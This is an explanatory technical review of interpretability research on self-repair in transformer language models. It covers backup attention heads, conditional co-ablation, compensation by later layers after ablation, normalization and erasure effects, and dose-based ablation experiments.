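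Both responses raise the logit difference. The evidence for the backup heads' response comes from the model's weights. McDougall and colleagues combined the matrices that the name movers write through with the matrices that later heads use to choose where to attend, using the 141 names that are single tokens in the vocabulary. The backup heads tended to avoid attending to whichever name the name movers had copied, while the negative heads favored it.

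It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. They don't seem to depend on the prediction of "Mary" itself. When McDougall and colleagues excluded the output vector for "Mary" from the change that reached these heads, most responded about as before. Some other part of the name movers' output must be suppressing them.

Gong and colleagues measured how the contributions shift when the name movers are removed, using direct logit attribution:

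| Heads | Attribution in the intact model | Attribution without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backup heads gain 1.11 and the other heads gain 1.17, which together replace about 90% of the 2.52 that the name movers supplied. The other heads include both negative heads, so their gain fits reasonably well with McDougall and colleagues' finding that copy suppression is a large part of the repair, but not all of it. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model.

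"Backup name mover" is also a loose label. Wang and colleagues gave it to the eight heads outside the other classes whose direct effect exceeded 2% after the removal, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, L10H2 and L11H9 copy both names, L11H2 favors "John", and L9H7 attends to the second "John".

Two of the eight backup heads, L9H0 and L9H7, can't respond to the removal because they are in layer 9 and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. Heads in the same layer receive the same input, so removing a name mover there doesn't change the output of these two heads. Any change in their effect has to come from normalization or later components. Similarly, the backup heads in layer 10 can respond to the removal of L9H6 and L9H9 but not L10H0.

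Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so trains the model to work without them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout.

### Looking for backups after the removal

Gong and colleagues developed a search method called conditional co-ablation. The experimenter supplies a set $S$ of heads already known to matter, here the three name movers, and the method looks for other heads whose removal has a larger effect when $S$ is missing than when $S$ is present.

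Let $z_M$ be the model's logits for the whole vocabulary after removing a set of heads $M$, and let $z_0$ be the intact logits. For each candidate head $u$, the method calculates two changes:

$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

The first is the effect of removing $u$ from the intact model. The second is the effect of removing $u$ from a model that has already lost $S$. The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

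$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability $p_t$ in the intact model and the result averaged over prompts:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2\right], \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t v_t$$

Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the variance nor the model's probabilities. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the method works on unlabeled prompts.

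In the earlier toy model, removing head B while head A is present changes nothing, so $\mathcal{E}(\delta z_B) = 0$. After A is removed, removing B lowers the margin from 3 to 1, and $\mathcal{E}(\delta z_{B|A})$ is about 0.18. B therefore gets a positive score. A head with no effect in either condition gets 0, and so does a head whose effect is large but the same in both.

### Why the intact model can hide a backup

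Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to any score based only on a head's own activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone from the intact model. The proof constructs a model with two candidate heads, a backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$, both with an activation of 1. The logits are:

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,a_b\right] w$$

The vector $w$ is the contribution that matters, $a_b$ is the activation of $b$, and $q$ is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are removed. The formula doesn't include the activation of $n$.

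While the main heads are present, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Removing $b$ has no effect, and neither does changing its activation slightly, since the derivative with respect to $a_b$ is $(1-q)w = 0$. The same is true of $n$, so any score computed from these results must rate the two heads equally. Once the main heads are removed, the bracket equals $a_b$. Removing $b$ then eliminates the contribution $w$, while removing $n$ still has no effect.

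The proof covers only perfectly dormant backup heads, and the real ones aren't perfectly dormant. It also doesn't rule out identifying backup heads from other evidence in the intact model, which could include their attention patterns. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small put an average of 0.19 of their attention on the correct name, compared with 0.03 for other heads.

A second result relates the score to interactions between heads. The interaction between two heads is the effect of removing both, minus the effects of removing each alone. For a larger group, the interaction is the part of the effect of removing the whole group that isn't explained by its individual heads and the interactions within its smaller groups. The difference $\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u$ equals the sum of all the interactions that involve $u$ and at least one head in $S$. With three name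 movers in $S$, there are seven such interactions: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. The method measures their total without measuring each one.

### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked how high the eight known backups ranked. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

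| Ranking method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation: growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model with and without its name movers. Even the gradient-based estimate reaches 0.938 if the experimenter calculates it in both conditions and takes the difference.

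Despite its score of 0.941, conditional co-ablation placed only four of the eight backups in its top eight, and about six in its top 20. Ranking heads by their attention to the correct name did slightly better overall, at 0.96, but this requires knowing the task. It also benefits from all eight backups being in the last three layers. Among the heads in those layers, conditional co-ablation scored 0.909 and the attention ranking 0.788.

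The comparison also favors conditional co-ablation in one respect, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore assembled a second set of five likely backups, three of them among the original eight, using only attention patterns, copying behavior and attributions in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, while removing heads one at a time from the intact model scored 0.444.

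Any damage to the model might make the same late heads more important. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When these sets were used in place of the name movers, the average score fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance. This is strong evidence that the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

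Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads compensate for the removed name movers. After the removal, they froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model. Freezing the method's top eight heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backup heads and 0.27 for eight random heads.

The known backups' attribution had risen by 1.11, but blocking that rise caused a drop of only 0.57, perhaps because later heads compensated again. A large drop from freezing heads also doesn't show that they are backups. The top eight heads from the gradient-based ranking included none of the known backups, yet freezing them caused a drop of 1.36. Some of these heads may repair the prediction in another way. For example, freezing a negative head would keep it suppressing "Mary" at its original strength.

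### Filling the gap in the circuit

A circuit can reproduce the intact model's behavior and still leave out the backups. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads. On its own, it came within 0.1 of the intact model's logit difference, while the full circuit differed by 0.46. They therefore added a stricter test, called completeness, which requires that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model have similar results.

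The 26-head circuit behaved similarly to the full model when the same random sets or whole classes of heads were removed from both. But a search for the worst cases found combinations of heads from several classes whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore still lacks components that affect how the model compensates for removed heads.

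Gong and colleagues applied a narrower version of the test, in which they removed only the name movers. Let $r(C)$ be the resulting drop in the logit difference when only the heads in $C$ are running, and $r(\Omega)$ the drop in the whole model. The incompleteness is:

$$D(C) = \left|\,r(\Omega) - r(C)\,\right|$$

For the circuit without backups, $D$ was 0.47. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced it to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. The circuit with the known backups scored 0.30. The lowest value, 0.18, came from adding heads ranked only by their effect after the removal. The top eight in that ranking included just one known backup, so $D$ can improve without finding most of the known backups.

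In another test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with either the selected heads or the known backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, which they describe as a close match. That gap is large, since removing the name movers and known backups lowers the logit difference by only 1.30 in total. Using random heads instead of the selected ones gave a gap only slightly larger, at 1.24.

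### Other models, and where the search has to start

The Mary and John circuit is the only one with documented backups, so Gong and colleagues used a different test for eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, and measured how much worse the model became at copying repeated random tokens. In all eight models, the damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as great as when the ten heads were chosen at random.

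The advantage over simpler choices was much less consistent. In three of the eight models, removing the ten next-strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the method's choices, and so did removing the heads with the largest separate effects. Averaged over model families, a gradient-based ranking from the intact model did slightly better than conditional co-ablation. The method finds heads that matter for copying in other models, but these results don't establish that these heads are backups.

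Even within GPT-2 small, the score is only a rough guide to which heads repair other kinds of damage. Gong and colleagues removed four different classes of heads, using three kinds of prompt for each, and measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. These contributions correlated positively with the method's ranking in 11 of the 12 cases, but the correlation averaged only 0.12.

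Conditional co-ablation also requires the experimenter to know which heads to remove first. A partial list can be enough, since the score for finding the backups was still 0.94 with only one name mover in $S$. Including wrong heads does more harm. Adding one head from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Removing heads one at a time can miss some that belong on the list, but the name movers were easy to find because they write directly to the output, so path patching could measure their direct effect.

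## How much of a removed head's effect do later layers restore?

When researchers removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, other heads replaced about 90% of their contribution, but that figure comes from one task in one small model. Two other studies measured such compensation more broadly, one by removing whole attention layers from a much larger model and the other by removing single heads on ordinary text. In both, later layers often restored a large part of the missing contribution, but the amount varied too much to summarize as a single percentage.

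### Removing whole layers from Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues studied Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They removed all of one layer's attention heads at once by replacing their output at the prompt's last position with their output on a different prompt. They then measured how far the logit of the intact model's top token fell, and averaged the results over 15 replacement prompts.

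For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than its attribution suggests. The damage should have been at least as large, since later layers also lose any information they would have read from the removed layer. A layer's attribution was only weakly correlated with the damage from removing it, except in the last few layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues calculated every later layer's attribution before and after the removal. In one example, they removed the attention heads in layer 18. The heads in layer 20 then promoted the top token much more strongly, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs that had been lowering the token's logit now lowered it less. The researchers named the increase in later attention layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

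They added up these changes to get the compensatory effect. If the experimenter removes the attention heads in layer $k$, it is:

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(\text{attention}_l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(\text{MLP}_l)$$

$\Delta\text{DE}$ is a layer's direct contribution to the logit after the removal minus its contribution before. The second sum starts at $k$ because removing a head in layer $k$ can change the output of that layer's MLP, which runs after the attention heads.

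Suppose the removed heads had added 2 to the logit. After their removal, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.2, and a later MLP's contribution rises from −1.0 to −0.3. Each change adds 0.7, so the compensatory effect is 1.4, or 70% of the loss, and the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.

In the middle of Chinchilla 7B, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The pattern was different at either end of the model. Removing early layers had large total effects, but those layers had almost no direct effect to restore. The last layers had few components after them that could compensate.

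McGrath and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the relationship between direct and compensatory effects at each layer. The line's slope is a better guide to how much later layers restored than the quality of its fit. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so removing these layers still made predictions worse, but by much less than their direct effects would suggest. The fit was best at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. That percentage measures how consistently compensation tracked the direct effect, and it would be 100% even if later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss.

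DeepMind trained this model without dropout, which is further evidence that compensation doesn't depend on dropout. But the study covered only factual prompts, and it couldn't show which heads within a layer were responsible. Removing a whole layer is also a drastic change, and the model might respond differently to losing a single head.

### Removing one head on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed heads one at a time, using text from the Pile instead of factual prompts. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million tokens each, and larger models, including Llama-7B, on fewer. For every token, they measured how much each head directly contributed to the logit of the actual next token. They also measured how much that logit changed when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text.

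They define self-repair as the part of the change in the logit that the head's own direct effect doesn't explain:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Both terms on the right are usually negative for a helpful head. Output from unrelated text adds almost nothing to the correct token's logit, so $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is roughly the negative of the head's direct effect.

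The table shows possible outcomes for a head with a direct effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda's own example is the one in which the logit falls by 0.2:

| Change in the correct token's logit | Self-repair | What happened after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | Later changes added nothing on balance |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | They restored part of the loss |
| 0 | 0.5 | They restored all of it |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | They added more than the head had supplied |
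| −0.8 | −0.3 | They made the loss worse |

Rushing and Nanda call the last case downstream breakage rather than repair, because later components perform worse without the head. The signs reverse for a head that lowers the correct token's logit. If its direct effect is −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.3, because later layers again offset part of the expected 0.5 increase.

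This definition is closely related to the compensatory effect. The logit is a sum of direct contributions, so any change that doesn't come from the removed head must come from later components or the final normalization. Self-repair is therefore the total change from these two sources.

### Why only the top 2% of tokens

Rushing and Nanda based their main comparison between models on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, because an average over all text would mostly reflect tokens where the head did almost nothing. Out of a million tokens, that is a different set of 20,000 for each head.

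The filter makes the measurement more likely to reflect the head's role rather than noise. But it selects tokens that the head strongly promotes, and Rushing and Nanda note that other components are probably promoting the same tokens. Repair could be easier on these tokens than on others, so the averages don't apply to a head's effect on text in general.

Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair on these tokens. In Pythia-1B, self-repair also appeared in averages over all million tokens. Removing the heads that later layers compensated for most still usually caused a small but noticeable drop in the logit.

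### How much the amount varies

Repair varied widely, even between heads in the same layer. Rushing and Nanda reject the idea that 70% of every late head's direct effect is restored. McGrath and colleagues' figure therefore summarizes repair only in the middle layers of one model on one kind of prompt, and can't be used to correct ablation results for other layers, models or kinds of prompt.

The effect of removing a given head also varied from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted results for four heads in Pythia-410M, using 5,000 tokens for each. For L22H11 and L20H6, later layers restored part of the direct effect on average, but results for individual tokens varied widely around that average. For L23H1 and L20H14, removal didn't reliably cause a larger loss on tokens where the head's direct effect was larger.

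L20H14 is the more surprising case because it often had a substantial direct effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later layers may restore almost all of that effect. A weak correlation alone can't establish this, since repair that varied at random could also produce one. Rushing and Nanda chose the four heads by hand, so the plots don't show how common such heads are.

The scatter led Rushing and Nanda to doubt that self-repair has a single clear explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute this, arguing that ordinary ablations remove a different amount of a component's signal on each prompt. If so, some of the scatter comes from the experiment rather than the model's response.

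Averaging percentages can make the results look even less regular. If later layers restore 1 logit of a 2-logit direct effect on one token, and add 0.2 logits on another where the direct effect was only 0.01 logits, the percentages are 50% and 2,000%. Their average is 1,025%, even though the head had almost no direct effect on the second token.

When Rushing and Nanda estimated how much of the repair came from normalization, they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. They warn that this changes what the average means. An average of 30% could mean that normalization restored 30% of the effect on every token, or that it restored all of the effect on 30% of tokens and none on the rest.

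In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) averaged the logits before dividing, so tokens with tiny direct effects couldn't dominate the result. They removed heads that copy the correct name on Mary and John prompts and compared Pythia models after the same direct loss of 0.5 logits. Pythia-410M restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12.

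In a second test, where the direct loss was 0.83 logits, Pythia-6.9B restored about a third of it. Chinchilla 7B is about the same size, but its middle layers restored about 70% on factual prompts. The two studies removed different components and used different prompts and measures, so we can't tell which difference caused the gap. The gap does show that size alone doesn't determine how much a model restores.

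### When removing a helpful head improves the prediction

On some tokens, self-repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so removing a head that had raised the correct token's logit raised that logit further. For example, Gupta and colleagues removed heads in Pythia-1B that had contributed 0.80 to the correct name's margin, and the margin rose by 0.23. Changes later in the model must have added about 1.02.

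This can happen because nothing in a transformer forces the later responses to add up to the missing amount. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. One later head responds by subtracting 0.4, and another would add 0.3 if the original head were absent. Removing the original head loses 0.5 but gains 0.7, so the logit rises by 0.2.

The type of ablation can also raise the correct token's logit. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the logit sometimes rose even though the head had been promoting that token. No later head or MLP could have responded, so the rise came from normalization.

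A higher logit doesn't always mean a better prediction. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit from all the logits, which removes any shift common to every token, but rescaling can still raise the correct token and its rivals together. If all logits grow by 2%, a correct token at 10 rises to 10.2 and a rival at 12 rises to 12.24, which worsens the correct token's odds against the rival.

### Responses that cancel out

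Self-repair is a net figure, so it can be near zero even when the removal changes the later layers' outputs. One later head might contribute 0.3 less because it lost information it used, while another compensates by contributing 0.3 more.

An experimenter can test whether a head's response matters by freezing the head to block that response, as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. The result can differ greatly from a sum of direct contributions. After Gupta and colleagues removed the name-copying heads in Pythia-12B, the changes in the attention heads' direct contributions added up to only 0.07 logits. Yet freezing the 34 heads with the largest helpful responses lowered the correct name's margin by a further 0.30. These heads were helping to preserve the prediction, despite the small net change. Part of the 0.30 may come from the effect of freezing on later components.

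Rushing and Nanda's measure also can't detect a backup for a head that acts only through other heads. A previous-token head, for example, has no direct effect on the prediction. If removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the formula gives −0.2, which counts as breakage. Without a backup, the logit might have fallen by 1, but the formula doesn't count the 0.8 that the backup restored. Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation of the study.

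### What a small or large effect shows

A head may contribute a lot even if removing it has little effect. In the middle of Chinchilla 7B, removing a layer that added 2 logits could lower the final logit by only 0.6. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation, so a small effect is weak evidence that a component contributed nothing.

It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that a head is necessary because its direct effect is large. Such a head did raise the token's logit in the intact run, but the model might have predicted the token without it.

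Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is important or irrelevant if later layers completely restore its contribution. Such a head contributed to the intact model's prediction, but the model can make the same prediction without it. To show both facts, an experimenter has to report the head's direct effect and how much the output changes after the head is removed.

A head's role also does not predict how much removing it reduces performance. In the six models that Wang tested, removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit from repetition, although the heads had the same role in every model.

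### Can circuit searches still find the important heads?

Researchers usually search for a circuit by removing components and keeping those whose removal changes the output. Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair harms these searches less than it might seem. Researchers only have to decide whether a head belongs in the circuit, so they don't need the exact size of its effect. A few heads also tend to have much larger effects than the rest. If one head has an effect of 2 and most others have effects below 0.1, the first head's effect is still 0.6 after later layers restore 70% of it, which is easy to find.

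McGrath and colleagues similarly expect automated searches to have some signal left, because later layers usually restore only part of the lost effect. They had set out to automate ablation studies, and discovered the compensation while investigating how the network changed under repeated ablations.

This argument is reasonable for a head whose effect is large and only partly restored, but it is weaker when later layers restore more of one head's effect than another's. Suppose one head has a direct effect of 1 and another has a direct effect of 0.3, and later layers restore 90% of the first head's effect and none of the second's. Removing the first then has a net effect of 0.1 and removing the second has a net effect of 0.3, so the search ranks them in the wrong order. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that borderline heads may fall on the wrong side of the cutoff.

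They also acknowledge that repair may be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of prompts. This matters because circuit searches normally use such prompts. Their evidence that repair is partial comes from averages over varied text, but on the Mary and John task, removing all three name movers reduced the model's logit difference by only 5% to 11%.

How much the search method matters depends on the task. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by removal and by restoration, the two rankings correlated at 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task, but at only 0.10 on a task in which GPT-2 XL had to complete a year with a later one. Factors other than self-repair could also cause such disagreement, and a correlation over all heads can be low even when both methods find the same few important ones. But researchers who use removal alone can't tell whether restoration would rank the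 heads similarly.

The argument also doesn't cover dormant backups, which have no effect to find until the main head is gone.

A search that removes heads permanently as it goes can discard the main head and keep its backup. In the toy model where head B substitutes for head A, removing A leaves the margin at 3, so the search discards A. Removing B then lowers the margin to 1, so the search keeps B. The resulting circuit gives the right answer, but it leaves out A, which supplied 2 points of the margin in the intact model, and includes B, which supplied none.

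## Do later layers switch on a backup, or release a signal that was already there?

Later layers can restore part of a removed head's contribution in two ways. Another component may start supplying what is missing, as head B did in the toy model, which makes the head redundant. Or a later component that had been canceling part of the head's output may stop because there is nothing left to cancel. In that case the head is not redundant, because no other component can replace it, and its direct effect overstated how much of its output reached the prediction.

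### Dropout in training

Dropout was the first explanation for backup heads, but it can't be the general cause, since DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without it and without related methods that skip whole layers at random. It is therefore unclear why a model would learn to compensate for missing heads. Nobody removes heads when a model is in ordinary use, so any parameters that protect against removal seem to serve no purpose. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would give an advantage to networks that tolerate such failures. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture.

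Either kind of dropout would explain why a model learned to compensate, but not what happens inside it when a head is missing.

### A smaller stream makes the logits larger

Some compensation happens without any head or neuron responding. If removing a head makes the final vector $r$ smaller, the model divides $r$ by a smaller scale $\sigma$, which increases the effect of everything that remains.

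Rushing and Nanda derived the size of this effect for a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP in a layer read the same input, so only the final normalization comes after a last-layer head. Let $\Delta a$ be the change in the head's output, $\Delta\text{DE}$ the resulting change in its direct effect, and $\sigma'$ the new scale. The correct token's new logit is:

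$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r+\Delta a)\cdot u_t}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

Subtracting the old logit gives the change:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and the scale shrinks so that $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. The new logit is $1.02 \times 9.5 = 9.69$. It has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.19, although no component changed its output.

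The benefit to the prediction is smaller than that, because other tokens' logits grow too. If another token's logit started at 6, it rises to 6.12. The correct token's lead, originally 4, is now 3.57 instead of the 3.5 it would have been at the old scale. Normalization therefore restored 0.19 of the correct token's logit but only 0.07 of its lead. It also can't change the tokens' ranking, because it multiplies every logit by the same positive number.

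The scale usually shrinks because components tend to write in similar directions. When a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components are probably promoting it too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. Removing that output shortens the stream, and replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. For L11H2 in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the scale shrank on 90.66% of tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

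Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers and models. They treat the figure as a sign that normalization's contribution is substantial, not as a precise measurement. Without the limits they placed on each token's percentage, the averages were too extreme to interpret. Elsewhere they describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If later layers restored 70% of a head's direct effect in total, and normalization restored 30% of that direct effect, normalization would account for about 43% of the repair.

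An experimenter can exclude this kind of repair by keeping the normalization scale fixed during the ablation. Rushing and Nanda had originally assumed that self-repair was intentional, but they became more cautious after finding that normalization was partly responsible. Other cases of self-repair may also be side effects of putting a model in a state that never occurred in training.

### Neurons that stop canceling

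Rushing and Nanda illustrate the second mechanism with two components. An early component contributes 1.0 to a logit. A later one reads that output and contributes −0.7, so together they add 0.3. If the experimenter removes the early component, the later one has no output to read and also contributes 0. The logit therefore drops by 0.3. Because the early component's direct effect was 1.0, the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair.

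A true backup can produce the same number. Suppose the early component again contributes 1.0, while the later one contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.7 when the early one is missing. The logit again drops by 0.3. Removing the later component as well shows the difference:

| Components removed | Combined contribution if the later one cancels | Combined contribution if the later one substitutes |
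|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| The early one | 0 | 0.7 |
| The later one | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

If the later component normally suppresses a signal that is already there, removing it improves the prediction, and removing both components is no worse than removing the early one alone. If the later component is a backup, removing it affects the prediction only when the early one is also gone.

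Rushing and Nanda call the later component's cancellation "erasure" and the disappearance of that cancellation "anti-erasure". Copy suppression heads and some neurons behave this way. To find such neurons, they removed head L10H11 from Pythia-160M, looked at the tokens where the last MLP layer compensated most, and picked the neuron in that layer that compensated most on each token. That neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the removal. The layer as a whole was nearly always raising that logit, so measuring only whole layers would have missed the erasure. Picking the neuron with the largest increase favors neurons that started low, which may exaggerate the pattern somewhat.

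A few neurons can provide much of this compensation. Each MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on more than 40% of the selected tokens, the top neuron alone restored at least 10% of L30H8's direct effect. But the neurons responsible differ between prompts. When Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons in Pythia-160M that compensated most for L10H11 on each token, no neuron appeared in more than 16% of the lists. Many other neurons changed slightly in opposite directions, and those changes largely canceled out.

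In Chinchilla 7B, the balance between the two kinds of response depended on the depth of the removed layer. When McGrath and colleagues removed earlier attention layers, later attention layers accounted for much more of the compensation. By layer 23, where compensation followed the direct effect most closely, nearly all of it came from MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit and now lowered it less, rather than from other heads taking over.

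### Does a later head find the task undone?

The iterative inference hypothesis predicts real backups. It holds that the residual stream carries a guess at the final answer, which each layer updates to reduce the remaining error. Rushing and Nanda describe how this could produce self-repair. An early component writes a signal that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing. Several later heads can do it. The first one does, and writes a signal that the task is complete, so the others don't repeat it. If the experimenter removes that head, the original signal is still there, and a later head responds to it.

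Results from GPT-2 small give some support to the idea that later layers release a signal that was already there. Rushing and Nanda observed the model's backup name movers copying names on more general text with no heads removed, so these heads don't act only as backups. Rushing and Nanda also replaced the backup name movers' input with the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began copying the name. This would happen if both groups respond to the same information and something written to the residual stream between them normally suppresses the backups.

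In another test, Rushing and Nanda fed a head's output back into its own input. If the output includes a signal that the task is complete, the head should then do less. L21H1 in GPT-2 medium did, and the reduction grew in proportion when they added one, three or five times its output. But other heads did more, and some showed a mixture of both responses. A head never reads its own output in a normal run, so the experiment shows what these heads can respond to rather than what they usually do.

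The hypothesis fits poorly with heads with specialized jobs. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that later layers don't repair previous-token and induction heads. The S-inhibition heads in the Mary and John circuit also fit poorly, because they are one step in a longer computation that doesn't seem to be repeated across layers. Some tasks may be too basic or too complicated for several layers to attempt in turn.

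*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, cites self-repair as evidence for iterative inference. This is weak evidence because the hypothesis was meant to explain self-repair, and both normalization and erasure can produce self-repair without any layer detecting what earlier layers left undone.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a single mechanism explains self-repair, and that it already operates before any component is removed. A later component opposes an earlier one in proportion to the earlier one's signal, so weakening the signal weakens the opposition. Ordinary ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it only compares the model with and without the component. They therefore varied the signal in steps.

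They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. They kept only the pairs that a model judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that contributed heavily to the judgment, which they call the core. Replacing the core's values with those from the partner statement reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%.

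The dose, $\lambda$, sets how much of the core's information about truth remains. If a core neuron has activation $a(x)$ on the statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, the experimenter sets it to:

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(a(x)-a(x')\big)$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the neuron keeps its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$, its value is halfway between its values for the two statements, so it doesn't distinguish them. At $\lambda = -1$, it has the partner's value and indicates the wrong answer.

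Since a neuron's activation is a single number, any ablation of it corresponds to some dose. Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero during the true statement gives a dose of −2, so the neuron indicates "false" more strongly than it does on the false statement. For a pair with activations of 4.5 and 3.5, the same intervention gives a dose of −8, four times as large, because the two activations are closer together.

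Unequal doses probably contribute to the scatter in self-repair, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, but they didn't repeat Rushing and Nanda's measurements on ordinary text, where no partner statement defines a dose. Unequal doses also wouldn't explain why different neurons compensate on different prompts.

### A straight-line response

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later parts of the model supported the correct answer. They studied units, meaning individual neurons and other fixed directions in which heads and MLPs write, and chose those that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. To measure a unit's contribution $E_r$, they held the core at the corresponding dose, replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how far the correct answer's margin fell. A negative contribution means the unit had been reducing that margin.

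They found that the contribution is approximately a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The term $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about truth. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative slope is called a counterweight because it opposes the core's signal, and one with a positive slope is called a relay because it passes the signal on.

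These four neurons show how differently such lines can behave. The last three columns follow from the fitted values:

| Neuron | own | $\gamma$ | Intact ($\lambda=1$) | No signal ($\lambda=0$) | Reversed ($\lambda=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 27, no. 13033 | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |
| Llama, layer 23, no. 8972 | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 | 0.017 |
| Mistral, layer 24, no. 4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
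| Qwen, layer 27, no. 15192 | 0.149 | 0.049 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.100 |

The first neuron opposes the correct answer at all three doses, but less so as the core's signal weakens. That change would count as repair in an ablation study. The last neuron relays the core's signal, so weakening the core also weakens this neuron's contribution, which adds to the damage.

Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues describe these 68 as following the law, but they tested only whether the slope differed from zero, not whether the response followed a straight line. For some of the 68, the simplest version of the line explained less than 10% of the variation in their contributions. But when the line could have different starting points for true and false statements, it explained 82% to 91% of the variation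 for the median unit in each model.

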